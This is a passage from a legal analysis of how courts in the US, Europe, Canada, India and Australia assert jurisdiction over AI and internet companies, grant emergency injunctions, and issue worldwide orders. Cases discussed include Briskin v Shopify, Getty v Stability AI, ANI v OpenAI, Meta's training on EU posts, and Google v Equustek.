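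Specific jurisdiction depends on the connection between the defendant, the state and the particular claim. Courts had struggled to say what connection was enough when a website was open to everyone. Many required "differential targeting", which Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Substantially Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over E-Commerce Businesses* (2025) explains as aiming conduct expressly at the state. Under that test, a company that treated every state alike could argue that it had not targeted the state where it was sued.

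The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, rejected that argument in *Briskin v. Shopify* on 21 April 2025. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, had used his iPhone to buy from an online shop whose payments ran through Shopify, a Canadian company. He alleged that Shopify secretly put tracking software on his phone and used his data to build a profile of him. A lower court and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel had found no jurisdiction, but a larger panel reversed them.

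Bloomberg Law summarises the test as three questions: whether Shopify expressly aimed its conduct at California, whether the claims arose out of that conduct, and whether it was fair to make Shopify defend itself there. The court answered yes to all three. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) lists three precedents that the judges overruled by name, along with any others that required differential targeting. The judges thought such a requirement would have the "perverse effect" of protecting companies that aim at every state.

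Shopify's position resembled that of an AI provider whose model runs inside another firm's product. Briskin dealt with the shop and may not have known that Shopify was involved. After this ruling, a foreign provider that collects data from Californians through its business customers cannot avoid jurisdiction just because consumers don't know it is involved, or because it offers the same service everywhere.

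*Briskin* has limits as a precedent for AI. It does not bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit, and the judges assumed that Briskin's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. Shopify also had direct contact with Briskin, because its software was on his phone. If someone in Texas uses a foreign model to make a fake image of a Californian, the provider has had no contact with the victim, and a court might well find that it never aimed its conduct at California.

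Under a federal rule, a foreign company may have to answer a claim under federal law because of its contacts with the country as a whole, even if it has too little connection to any one state. But the rule does not apply to claims under state law, which include most claims over personal injury or fake images.

### When the law stops at the border

A court with power over a company may still find that the law does not cover what the company did abroad. In the United States, judges presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. If Congress has not, they identify the conduct that the statute mainly concerns and ask whether it took place in the United States.

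The presumption against applying US statutes abroad can undo a large award. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction machinery, won about $96 million from a group of European companies that had sold products under its trademarks, nearly all of them outside the United States. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court set the judgment aside without questioning the trial court's power over the sellers. It held that the trademark provisions cover only the use of a mark in commerce within the country.

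Foreigners who sue in the developer's home country can face the same presumption. The European Community sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco in New York under an American racketeering law, and the Supreme Court held in 2016 that private claimants cannot use that law to recover for injuries suffered abroad.

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows the same separation in English law. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of copying millions of them to train the image model Stable Diffusion. The High Court had power over Stability because Stability was an English company. But English copyright law prohibits copying in the United Kingdom, and according to William Fry, an Irish law firm, Stability trained the model on an Amazon cluster outside the country. By the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc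 v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* recounts that Getty dropped the training claim and a claim about the model's outputs, and that its database rights claim fell too.

Getty's remaining argument was that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which English law prohibits importing or dealing in. The judge rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not store Getty's photographs. A month later she gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important" in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of England and Wales). If Getty wins on appeal, a claimant could challenge a model imported into the UK without proving where its developer trained it.

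Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, points out that the Ontario ruling did not decide the equivalent Canadian question of whether the publishers' claims fall within the territorial scope of Canada's Copyright Act. The judge had relied on a Supreme Court precedent about material transmitted into or out of Canada. Stephens reports in *No Surprise* that Sookman objects that the precedent concerned the right to communicate a work to the public, whereas the publishers complain of copying. OpenAI may therefore lose on jurisdiction and still defeat part of the case because it did the copying outside Canada.

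Copyright law is unusually territorial, so these cases probably make claims about dangerous behaviour look harder to bring than they are. A claim about what a model does to people in the court's own country does not depend on where the developer trained it. But a claimant who challenges the training itself, for example to have dangerous material removed from the data, may win a hearing and then find that local law does not cover training done abroad.

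### The dispute in Delhi

An Indian judge has taken a much broader view than Getty's lawyers felt able to argue. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 over the use of its articles in training and in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI objected that its servers were in the United States. Justice Amit Bansal dealt with that objection in his 24 July 2026 ruling on ANI's request for an interim injunction.

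He treated power over the company and the reach of the law as separate issues, as AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) explains. The first was easy to decide because ANI has its head office in Delhi, and Indian law lets copyright owners sue where they do business. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT to users in the city, and the disputed answers had appeared in India.

The judge considered how far the Copyright Act reaches and described training as a series of steps that begins when OpenAI accesses articles from India. He saw no reason to look only at the "terminal step", which is storage on a foreign server. Otherwise, SCC Online's *Delhi HC’s Threefold Test for AI Training* reports, infringers could escape Indian law by moving that step abroad. He also thought the claim about training was hard to separate from the claim about answers, which users receive in India.

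The judge nevertheless refused the injunction, finding that OpenAI's use of the articles was probably lawful under an exception for research. Both that finding and his views on jurisdiction are provisional. AZB & Partners note that the trial court could still decide that Indian law does not govern every part of training abroad.

Both sides have since challenged the ruling. ANI appealed against the refusal, and two judges of the same court asked OpenAI to respond on 15 September (Srivastava, *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, 2026). On 21 November OpenAI asked the court to overturn the finding that Indian law applies. It argues that merely accessing an article does not infringe copyright and that the training claim "concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot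 cover overseas AI*, 2026). ANI replies that training starts with taking content from its website in India. The court had listed the appeal for 5 December 2026.

OpenAI has a good reason to contest a finding in a case it is winning. If accessing a website makes training subject to the law of the website's country, a developer that collects text from all over the world could face the copyright law of nearly every country. Not all of those countries have the exception that protected OpenAI in India.

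### With or without a local subsidiary

A provider that stays out of a country may still be subject to that country's courts. Justice Kimmel found jurisdiction without needing the provider to have an office in Ontario, and a claimant can sue under Article 79(2) even if the provider has no office in the EU. In Europe, staying out can even increase a company's exposure. Article 7(2) gives EU companies some certainty about where claimants can sue them, while companies from elsewhere face each country's own rules. France, for example, lets its nationals sue a foreign company at home even if the dispute has no other connection with France, and EU law extends this right to anyone domiciled there. The claimant can then enforce the French judgment in the other member states.

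A provider without an EU establishment also has no right to deal mainly with one data protection authority. OpenAI had no European establishment when Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, so no national regulator could act as its lead authority.

The provider mostly gains time. A claimant must deliver the court papers abroad, often through official channels under the 1965 treaty that the Amsterdam bailiff used, and this can take months. In the United States, a plaintiff can sometimes avoid the treaty by serving the company's American subsidiary instead. The delay matters less in an emergency, because the treaty lets judges order provisional measures before the formalities are complete.

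EU law partly fills the gap by requiring many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. The GDPR imposes this duty, and the AI Act imposes a similar one on foreign providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source models. Regulators can write to the representative, but it is of limited use to someone who wants to sue. In 2021 the High Court in London held that a claimant could not sue a GDPR representative for the foreign company's breaches.

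A local subsidiary does not necessarily give a court power over its foreign parent. In *Daimler*, the German carmaker's American subsidiary sold large numbers of cars in California, but the Supreme Court held that California's courts could not hear a claim against the parent over events in Argentina. Similarly, a local sales office would not be enough to give an American court power over an AI company's foreign parent in a claim about events elsewhere.

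## How judges decide emergency requests

A claimant who has found a court with power over the provider must still persuade the judge to act before trial. Each legal system has a test meant to limit the damage if the judge's provisional view is wrong. These tests differ enough that a claimant could win in one country and lose in another on the same evidence.

### The tests in five countries

| Country | Strength of the claim | Harm or urgency | What else the judge weighs | Protection for the defendant |
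|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | A serious question to be tried | Damages would not be an adequate remedy | Balance of convenience | Claimant's promise to cover losses, almost always |
| Canada | A serious question to be tried | Irreparable harm | Balance of convenience, including the public interest | Usually the same promise |
| United States | Likely to succeed | Irreparable harm is likely | Balance of hardships, and the public interest | A bond, in an amount the judge sets |
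| Netherlands | Likely enough to succeed to justify an order now | An urgent interest | Both sides' interests | Security, if the judge requires it |
| Germany | More likely than not, on a summary review | Urgency, which a claimant can lose by waiting | Whether the claimant can fairly wait for the main case | Security, if the judge requires it, and liability for losses |

The English test comes from *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), in which the House of Lords held that judges should not try to resolve conflicting evidence at this stage. The claimant only has to show a serious question to be tried, meaning that its claim is not frivolous. The judge then asks whether damages would compensate the claimant if it wins at trial, and whether the claimant could compensate the defendant if the claimant loses. If that does not settle the matter, the judge considers the balance of convenience,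 meaning which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. If the two sides are about even, the judge normally leaves things as they are, which helps a provider whose model is already on the market.

Canada's Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *RJR-MacDonald* (1994). Tobacco companies asked to delay new packaging rules while they challenged them in court, and the judges refused because the public interest in health outweighed the cost of new packets. They also explained that "irreparable" describes the nature of the harm and not its size, so a small loss may qualify, and a huge one may not if the defendant can pay for it.

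The American test is stricter. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough if the claim was strong. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, and that even if harm was likely, the Navy's need to train its crews outweighed the harm to the whales.

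This requirement works poorly for unlikely but catastrophic harms. Suppose the hospitals in the earlier example can show a 5 percent chance that attackers will use the model to shut down an intensive care unit before the trial. A 5 percent chance is not "likely", even though most people would want that risk dealt with at once. An English judge has more freedom to weigh how bad the harm would be against the burden of preventing it.

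Dutch and German judges ask more directly about urgency. A Dutch judge considers whether the claimant can reasonably wait for an ordinary lawsuit, estimates how that lawsuit would end, and weighs the interests on each side. In Germany, the claimant must show that both its claim and the urgency are credible. The standard of proof is lower than at trial, since a fact counts as established if it is even slightly more likely to be true than false.

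### Irreparable harm and the cost of a mistake

Fake sexual images easily count as irreparable harm, and so would a patient's death during an attack on a hospital, but the harm alleged in commercial complaints about AI often does not. In March 2025, a federal judge in California refused to stop Anthropic from training its models on song lyrics while music publishers were suing it. The publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair, or clearly defined which songs the order would cover. Anthropic had already agreed to keep its existing filters against reproducing lyrics in its models' outputs.

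The balance of convenience favours narrow requests. If a claimant asks a provider to block one kind of image, the provider loses little by complying, even if the claim later fails. Withdrawing the whole model would also affect every customer who uses it harmlessly, and the judge has to take them into account. Requests to stop the development of models altogether are even harder to justify on this test.

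Claimants also have reason to limit what they ask for because they may have to provide security for the defendant's losses. If a model earns €1 million a day in a country and a judge wrongly keeps it off the market for 18 months, the provider could claim more than €500 million. American judges often require only a token bond from public-interest groups, and English courts usually do not ask a public authority enforcing the law to promise to cover such losses. In Germany and the Netherlands, a claimant who enforces an order that is later overturned may have to pay for the losses even if it acted in good faith. Offlimits did not have to put up security in Amsterdam, but that alone did not remove the risk of having to pay.

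### Acting without the provider, and making it act

In an extreme emergency, a judge may issue an order after hearing only the claimant. In the American federal courts, such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once. English judges expect the claimant to notify the defendant unless there is no time or notice would let the defendant defeat the order. A claimant who appears alone must tell the judge about the points against its own case. Germany's Constitutional Court has insisted since 2018 that civil courts normally give the defendant a chance to answer, though the defendant's reply to the claimant's warning letter may be enough. Dutch judges make such orders mainly in intellectual property cases.

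A claimant seldom needs to seek an order without warning the AI provider, because the provider can hardly hide a model that millions of people use. The main exception is evidence, because a provider could delete its logs. Otherwise, the judge usually has good reason to hear from the provider before ruling, since it knows far more about the model than the claimant or the court. Shortening the notice period often makes this possible in urgent cases.

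Common-law judges are also more cautious about ordering a defendant to do something (a mandatory order) than about ordering a defendant to stop. The distinction is hard to apply online. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to order the broadcaster CBC to remove a murder victim's name and photograph from its website while a case was pending. The court treated removal as a positive act, so the prosecution had to show a strong case and not just a serious question. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), an actress wanted YouTube to remove a film in which she appeared for five seconds. The Ninth Circuit held that she too was seeking a mandatory order, so the law and facts had to clearly favour her.

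A provider ordered to stop its model from producing certain images may have to write new filters or retrain the model. Its lawyers will therefore probably argue that the order is mandatory rather than prohibitory and must meet the higher standard. English courts care less about the label. In 2009 the Privy Council advised judges to choose whichever course seems likely to cause the least irremediable harm if it turns out to be wrong. A claimant in any of these countries is probably safest asking the provider to switch off a function, which takes little work and is easy to reverse.

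### Cologne refuses to stop Meta

Four requests in Europe show how the tests work on AI companies, and how quickly.

| Court | Request | Filed | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish High Court | Stop X using public posts to train Grok | 6 August 2024 | Temporary undertaking on 8 August, permanent on 4 September | 2 and 29 |
| Cologne | Stop Meta training on public posts | 12 May 2025 | Refused on 23 May | 11 |
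| Schleswig | Stop the same training after it had begun | 27 June 2025 | Refused on 12 August | 46 |
| Amsterdam | Stop Grok's sexual images | 19 February 2026 | Granted on 26 March | 35 |

On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, and on their exchanges with its AI. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court to stop Meta from using the posts. The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the request the next day. It published its reasons on 27 May, the day the training began.

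The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The judges accepted that Meta wanted a model suited to local habits and could not reliably build one with less private data. The posts were already public, Meta removed some identifying details, and users could object or make their posts private.

The judges admitted that this protection had gaps. People could not object if their picture appeared on a friend's account or if a school or club had posted their details. Users who had posted before late June 2024 had no reason to expect that Meta would train AI on their posts. The judges still thought Meta's interest was stronger, partly because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

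The judges also accepted that nobody can easily remove data from a trained model. Meta answered that it would leave the data out of future training, so the information would gradually fade, and the consumer organisation did not rebut this in detail. The judges concluded that the risk of irreversible harm was at least smaller. Meta's argument is weaker for its Llama models, because it has published their weights and the information will not fade from copies people have already downloaded. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025) complains that the judgment never mentions Llama.

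The judges put aside harms the model might cause later, such as spreading disinformation, because they thought these were not yet foreseeable enough and that people could bring separate claims about them. Anyone who tries to stop training because of what a finished model might do can expect the same answer.

Pesch, a law professor, gives an unflattering account of the hearing, based on what she was told by two people who attended, one involved on the consumer organisation's side and one an independent observer. They said the judges suggested that Meta wait two or three months or start with one of its platforms, and that Meta refused. They also said the judges stated that combining Facebook and Instagram data would clearly break the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, but the next day the judges ruled that it did not.

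The Irish data protection authority, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, had published a short statement on the night before the hearing saying that Meta could go ahead with its plan if it took certain measures. According to Pesch's sources, the judges said they would probably have to agree with the regulator. She suspects that they did not want to obstruct a fashionable technology. She concedes that judges are entitled to change their minds after a hearing, and there is no direct evidence of pressure. But a court with eleven days to decide will naturally rely on a regulator that has spent months on the same plan.

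The judges did not have time to refer the difficult questions to the EU's Court of Justice, and said that a court hearing the main case would have to consider a referral. Their refusal of the emergency request was final. The parties could still bring separate main proceedings, as heise online's *Urgent decision* notes, but Meta would already have trained on the posts by then.

### Who must prove that a safeguard works

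The claimant normally has to prove its case, but data protection law puts part of the burden on the company. In Cologne, Meta had to show that it needed the data. The relaxed standard of proof helps whichever side has to prove something, so on this point it helped Meta.

Meta submitted a statement from one of its product managers as evidence that the objection form worked. The consumer organisation described cases in which the form had failed. The judges decided that a few failures did not indicate a general problem with the form beyond normal error rates.

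In Amsterdam, a few tests had been enough to defeat the companies' assurances about Grok. The outcomes probably differed because the judges were asking different questions. The companies in Amsterdam had denied that Grok could still make the images, and a single video could disprove that. Meta only had to show that its form worked for ordinary users, which it could do even if the form sometimes failed. A few screenshots are therefore most useful to a claimant when they contradict an absolute promise.

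The Cologne judgment described the manager's statements as affirmations in lieu of an oath, a German form of evidence in which lying is a crime. Pesch's sources said the statements did not meet the formal requirements. One had only an informal electronic signature, and the other was a copy that Meta produced at the hearing. The manager lived in California, so the threat of a German prosecution may not have worried him much. Pesch stresses that she has no evidence that he said anything false. She criticizes the judges for relying heavily on statements that were thin and that described the objection form only as it worked at the time.

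The Cologne judges applied a lower standard of proof to the request for an interim injunction than they would at trial. Max Schrems, who leads the privacy group noyb, said after the ruling that an interim injunction requires much more proof than an ordinary lawsuit, according to *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, a German news report. His claim is wrong as a statement of the law, but it is easier to defend as a description of what claimants face, because they have a few weeks to gather evidence and no access to the company's records.

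The two sides' tests differ greatly in value as evidence, because a single genuine failure proves that a safeguard can fail, while a dozen successful blocks prove very little. If a safeguard has a 1 percent chance of failing on each independent attempt, a company that runs 100 tests has about a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no failures. It would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. Even then, a service that receives a million such requests a day could produce up to 10,000 prohibited outputs daily.

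Someone can forge a screenshot, leave out earlier messages or use an old version of the model. Claimants can reduce doubt by recording the whole session with the date, account and exact prompts, and by giving the provider enough detail to repeat the test. A judge can then ask the provider for its failure rate in each product, the number of tests behind it and the relevant logs. If the provider answers in general terms, the judge may reasonably doubt its assurance, as the Amsterdam judge did.

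### Schleswig refuses because of delay

A month after Meta began the training, a Dutch foundation called SOMI tried to stop it in another German court. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) thought Meta was very probably breaking the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, such as data about health and religion. The judges were concerned about people who had no account but appeared in other people's posts. Meta had said its model was very unlikely to output private individuals' data, though it could not rule this out, and the judges inferred from this that the model must contain such data.

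The judges refused the injunction anyway, because SOMI had waited too long. German consumer law presumes that such a case is urgent, but a claimant who delays can lose that presumption. Most German higher courts allow about a month, starting when the claimant knows for certain that a breach is coming. SOMI had received Meta's notices in April through its own Facebook account. It applied on 27 June, 74 days after the announcement and 31 days after the training began.

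SOMI argued that it had learned the full extent of Meta's plans only at the Cologne hearing. The judges replied that the consumer organisation in the Cologne case had filed by 12 May with the same information. They also held that disagreeing with the Cologne ruling did not make the matter urgent again. A second group in Germany therefore cannot safely wait to see whether the first one wins before filing its own request.

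Pesch objects that applying to prevent a future breach differs from applying to stop a present one, so failing to do the first in time should not rule out the second. Her argument has some force because the people whose data Meta was using had not delayed anything, and many of them did not know about the training. But the urgent procedure gives a claimant a large advantage, and a well-informed organisation that lets the deadline pass weakens its claim that it cannot wait.

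The rule is awkward for claims about AI because evidence often appears only after release. A group that sues at the announcement may have only predictions, which the Cologne judges were unwilling to consider. If it waits for evidence, a judge may decide that the case is no longer urgent. But the Schleswig judges said their answer would have been different if Meta had announced a limited use of data and then exceeded it. By the same logic, if a provider promises a safeguard that later proves defective, it should not benefit from the time people spent believing the promise.

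Dutch judges apply no fixed deadline of this kind, and ongoing harm can keep a case urgent. Offlimits applied 52 days after X launched the Grok editing feature. In Germany it might well have had to argue that the deadline ran from a later date, such as when it discovered that the January safeguards did not work. American courts also treat a long delay as a sign that the harm is not irreparable, though they decide case by case.

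### The Irish undertaking over Grok

In the summer of 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), X's lead privacy regulator in the EU, objected to X using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X had begun using the posts in May but did not add a dedicated opt-out until mid-July. The DPC asked X to stop using the posts or to postpone the next version of Grok, and X refused.

The DPC then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend the use of personal data when the need is urgent. The DPC's announcements date the application to 8 August, but The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024) reported it on 6 August. That day, Justice Leonie Reynolds allowed the DPC to serve its papers on X's Dublin company at short notice, according to Echo Live's *Irish watchdog takes Elon Musk's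 X to court over processing of personal*.

At the hearing two days later, X's barrister asked for more time because the issues were complex. She called the orders "draconian" and said they could prevent X from operating in Europe, and that X had used less than 0.001 percent of European users' public posts. Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data to train AI* reports that X had admitted in a letter to the DPC that a technical mistake had delayed the opt-out for some users. The judge would not postpone the case unless X first gave an undertaking.

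An undertaking is a formal promise to the court, and breaking it is contempt, just as breaking an injunction is. X promised to stop using the disputed posts from 10:30 the next morning. This bound X within two days, without the judge having to decide whether it had broken the law. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that on 4 September X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case.

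A provider's ordinary assurance is much weaker. When the companies behind Grok told Offlimits in 2026 that their safeguards worked, they risked no penalty if they were wrong. Under German law, a company's bare promise to stop breaking the law does not usually remove the presumption that it will do so again, so claimants ask for a promise backed by a contractual penalty.

The DPC had advantages that a victim or charity would lack. It had corresponded with X for some time, and the judge relied on the dates and the admission in X's letters. It was also suing X's European company in its home country, and the promise covered posts by users throughout the European Economic Area.

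But the undertaking was narrow. It concerned posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The regulator mentioned no duty to withdraw or retrain a model, and xAI released a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the hearing. The settlement also left open whether X could lawfully train Grok on public posts, and the Data Protection Commission (2025) began an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

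When Grok's sexual images caused an outcry, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced another inquiry on 17 February, two days before Offlimits applied to the Amsterdam court. The Commission did not announce a new application under section 134.

In November 2026 the DPC again objected to how X was training its AI, this time on information that Grok Bot, an AI agent, had collected about people other than its user. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, relaying a POLITICO story, reports that the DPC asked X to stop this training and that X confirmed it had suspended the practice. The report mentions no court application or order.

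The Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on 4 December, that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but had now committed not to. The DPC did not name the companies or describe the commitments as undertakings to a court. If a company breaks its commitment, the DPC will probably have to start a new investigation or go to the High Court, whereas a breach of X's 2024 undertaking would itself be contempt of court.

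## Orders that reach beyond the border

A judge who grants an order must also decide where it applies. X's 2024 undertaking in Dublin covered users' posts throughout the European Economic Area, and the Amsterdam order protects people who live in the Netherlands wherever the Grok user is. A court with power over a company can order it to change its behavior abroad and punish it at home for disobeying. Common-law lawyers call this acting *in personam*, on the person. A common-law judge with jurisdiction over the company can usually make a worldwide order, so the dispute is mostly about whether the judge should make one.

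### Freezing assets around the world

Judges issued worldwide orders long before they dealt with search engines. A freezing order stops a defendant from moving or hiding assets before trial. English courts at first applied it only to assets in England, but in 1988 the Court of Appeal extended it to assets anywhere. In one of the cases, Haiti was claiming $120 million from its former dictator, Jean-Claude Duvalier. He lived in France and could keep his money in any country, so an order limited to England would have done little to restrain him.

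Anyone who knowingly helps a defendant to break an English injunction may be in contempt of court, so a bank in Geneva could have got into trouble in London for following a customer's instructions, as Swiss law allowed. The judges therefore added a standard clause under which the order binds the defendant everywhere but does not affect outsiders abroad until a court in their own country enforces it. The main exception is anyone within the English court's jurisdiction who has written notice of the order and can prevent a breach abroad, such as a bank with its head office in London. A later clause allows even that bank to do what it reasonably believes the law of the place where it holds the account requires. The claimant must also promise not to enforce the order in another country without the English court's permission.

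The same arrangement would suit an order against an AI provider. A judge could forbid the provider from producing certain images anywhere, but not bind the foreign company that owns the servers until a court in that company's country gave effect to the order. The claimant would lose little, because the provider can change a hosted model without the server owner's help.

### Google and the missing distributor

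Canadian judges drew on freezing orders when they made the best-known worldwide order against an internet company. Equustek, a small technology firm in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling one of Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to make a competing device, the GW1000. Datalink at first defended the case, then abandoned it and left the province. Despite several court orders, it kept selling the GW1000 through its websites from an unknown location, mostly to customers outside Canada.

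In December 2012 a Canadian judge ordered Datalink to stop doing business through any website. Google, which had asked Equustek to get such an order, then removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its search results, but only on google.ca. Datalink moved its content to new pages. In June 2014 Justice Fenlon ordered Google to stop showing Datalink's websites in search results anywhere in the world until the trial. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld her order by seven votes to two in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017).

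Google was not a party to the case, and nobody accused it of acting unlawfully. Justice Abella wrote for the majority that courts have long made orders against outsiders whose help a wrongdoer needs, such as banks that hold frozen assets. She borrowed Justice Fenlon's example of a warehouse, which a judge can order to stop shipping a defendant's goods even if some customers live abroad.

Justice Abella held that a court with power over a company can control its conduct anywhere in the world when that is necessary for the court's order to work. She reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not work because Canadians could still find Datalink through another country's version of Google, and most of Datalink's buyers were abroad. She also thought the order reached less far abroad than it appeared to, because Google only had to act at the place from which it controls its search engine. Google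 admitted that it could do this easily. If the order required Google to break another country's law, the company could return to the British Columbia court with evidence and ask for a change. Google later asked for one after winning a ruling in California.

The first of her reasons has become weaker. In October 2017 Google began choosing search results by the user's location instead of the web address, so someone in Canada can no longer escape a Canadian block by typing google.com. Most buyers were abroad, which would still matter today, but relying on that is ambitious because it lets a Canadian court interfere in sales between a foreign seller and a foreign buyer. Her point about the place of control proves less than she thought. Every company controls its online service from somewhere, so on that view no order to an internet company would count as reaching abroad.

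Justices Côté and Rowe agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have used it. They called the order interim in form only, because Equustek had permission to seek default judgment but had gone about five years without applying for it. In their view, Google had not helped Datalink break the 2012 order, which Datalink broke simply by opening a website. The order against Google also needed constant attention, and judges had amended it at least seven times to add new Datalink sites. Buyers could still reach those sites through other search engines, links, emails or social media. Equustek also had alternatives, such as asking French courts to freeze Datalink's assets in France, which the appeal court that approved the worldwide order against Google had urged it to do.

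The two judges also rejected the comparison with freezing orders. A freezing order keeps assets in place until trial, whereas this one enforced rights that Equustek had yet to prove.

Some of these objections are weaker when the order is against an AI provider, because the provider's own model produces the harmful output. The objection about supervision is stronger, because nobody can list every prompt that gets around a filter the way a court can list Datalink's websites.

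### Two European rulings from 2019

The EU's Court of Justice considered worldwide orders twice within ten days in autumn 2019, and both times left it largely to national authorities and courts to decide whether to issue them.

*Google v CNIL* (2019) concerned the right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for one's own name. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing such links only from its European sites. Google had offered to hide the links on every version of its search engine from anyone searching in the requester's own country, but the CNIL thought this was not enough.

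The Court accepted that worldwide removal would protect people best. But 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, explains in its summary that many countries do not recognise this right, and that the balance between privacy and access to information is likely to vary widely between countries. The Court saw no sign that EU lawmakers had meant to extend the right beyond the EU. Google therefore had to remove the links for users throughout the EU, and to prevent or at least seriously discourage those users from reaching the links through its non-EU versions. A national authority or court may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against access to information by its own country's standards. But France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020 because no French statute gave the CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

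The second case began with a Facebook post that insulted an Austrian Green politician, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access* recounts that any Facebook user in the world could see the post, and that the Austrian court ordered Facebook to act immediately, before the case ended. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law allows a national court to order worldwide removal "within the framework of the relevant international law". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court held this because the EU directive on online services sets no territorial limit. The reference to international law gives judges little guidance, since all it clearly requires is the "genuine connection" that Ryngaert found vague.

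The Court also held that a judge can order a host to remove posts identical to the illegal one, and equivalent posts if the host does not have to assess each one independently. An AI filter has to make such an assessment every time, because every image is new. But this limit protects companies that host other people's posts, so a provider whose own model makes the image probably cannot rely on it.

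Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has had a general rule that national orders against illegal content on online services must reach no further than is strictly necessary for their purpose. This is close to Justice Abella's test, and a judge can still make a worldwide order if nothing narrower will work.

The Amsterdam judge banned undressing images of Dutch residents under the GDPR, the same law that the Court of Justice had declined to extend to searches made outside the EU. xAI might have argued that the GDPR no more applies to a Grok user in Brazil than to a Google user there. The comparison is imperfect because someone in Brazil may have a good reason to look for an old news story about a Dutch woman, but hardly has one to generate an image that undresses her without her consent.

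### The place of upload

Later in October 2019, the Delhi High Court drew the line differently in *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook*. Baba Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman, complained about videos and posts that repeated allegations from a book about him. Another judge had already barred the publisher from selling the book unless it removed those passages. Facebook, Google and Twitter were willing to block the material in India but not elsewhere.

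Justice Prathiba Singh ordered the companies to remove worldwide whatever users had uploaded from India, and to block within India whatever users had uploaded from abroad. She relied on the wording of India's Information Technology Act, which requires a platform to remove unlawful material from the "computer resource" that holds it. She reasoned that a video uploaded in India spreads from a computer there across the platform's whole network, so the platform must remove it from the whole network. Facebook appealed the order.

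This rule is fair to the person who posts, since someone in India can expect Indian law to apply to what they upload there. A platform can also see roughly where an upload came from. But a user who wants to keep a video online abroad can easily get around the rule by asking a friend in London to upload it, or by using a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from another country.

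### The Sydney stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread on social media. The next day, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X blocked them only for users in Australia. On 22 April Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia granted an urgent interim injunction requiring X to hide the posts from all its users, when X's lawyer had only just received the papers. Three weeks later, after hearing X's arguments, the judge refused to extend the order (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, 2024).

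Australia's Online Safety Act requires a platform to take "all reasonable steps" to remove material, and material counts as removed when no user in Australia can reach it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court* reports that the Commissioner's barrister pointed out how easily Australians can buy a VPN. Because they could still watch the video with one, the Commissioner could argue that only worldwide removal would meet the Act's literal definition.

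Capital Brief's *Judge says eSafety failed to establish global removal of stabbing video on X was a reasonable step* reports that the judge had no doubt X could reasonably have removed the posts everywhere. He held, however, that this was not the legal test. He thought comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws, was a powerful reason not to read the Act as letting an Australian official decide what the rest of the world may watch. He also worried that an injunction nobody could enforce might bring the court into disrepute. Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* summarises the court as holding that geoblocking is a reasonable step. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

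Justice Abella and Justice Kennett both knew that some people would get around a local block. She treated this as a reason to make the order worldwide, while he accepted it as a consequence of limiting the order to Australia. The Canadian courts relied on their general power to do what is just, but Justice Kennett had to interpret a statute that refers to users in Australia. The subject matter also differed, since most countries prohibit the sale of pirated goods, whereas many allow people to watch footage of a crime.

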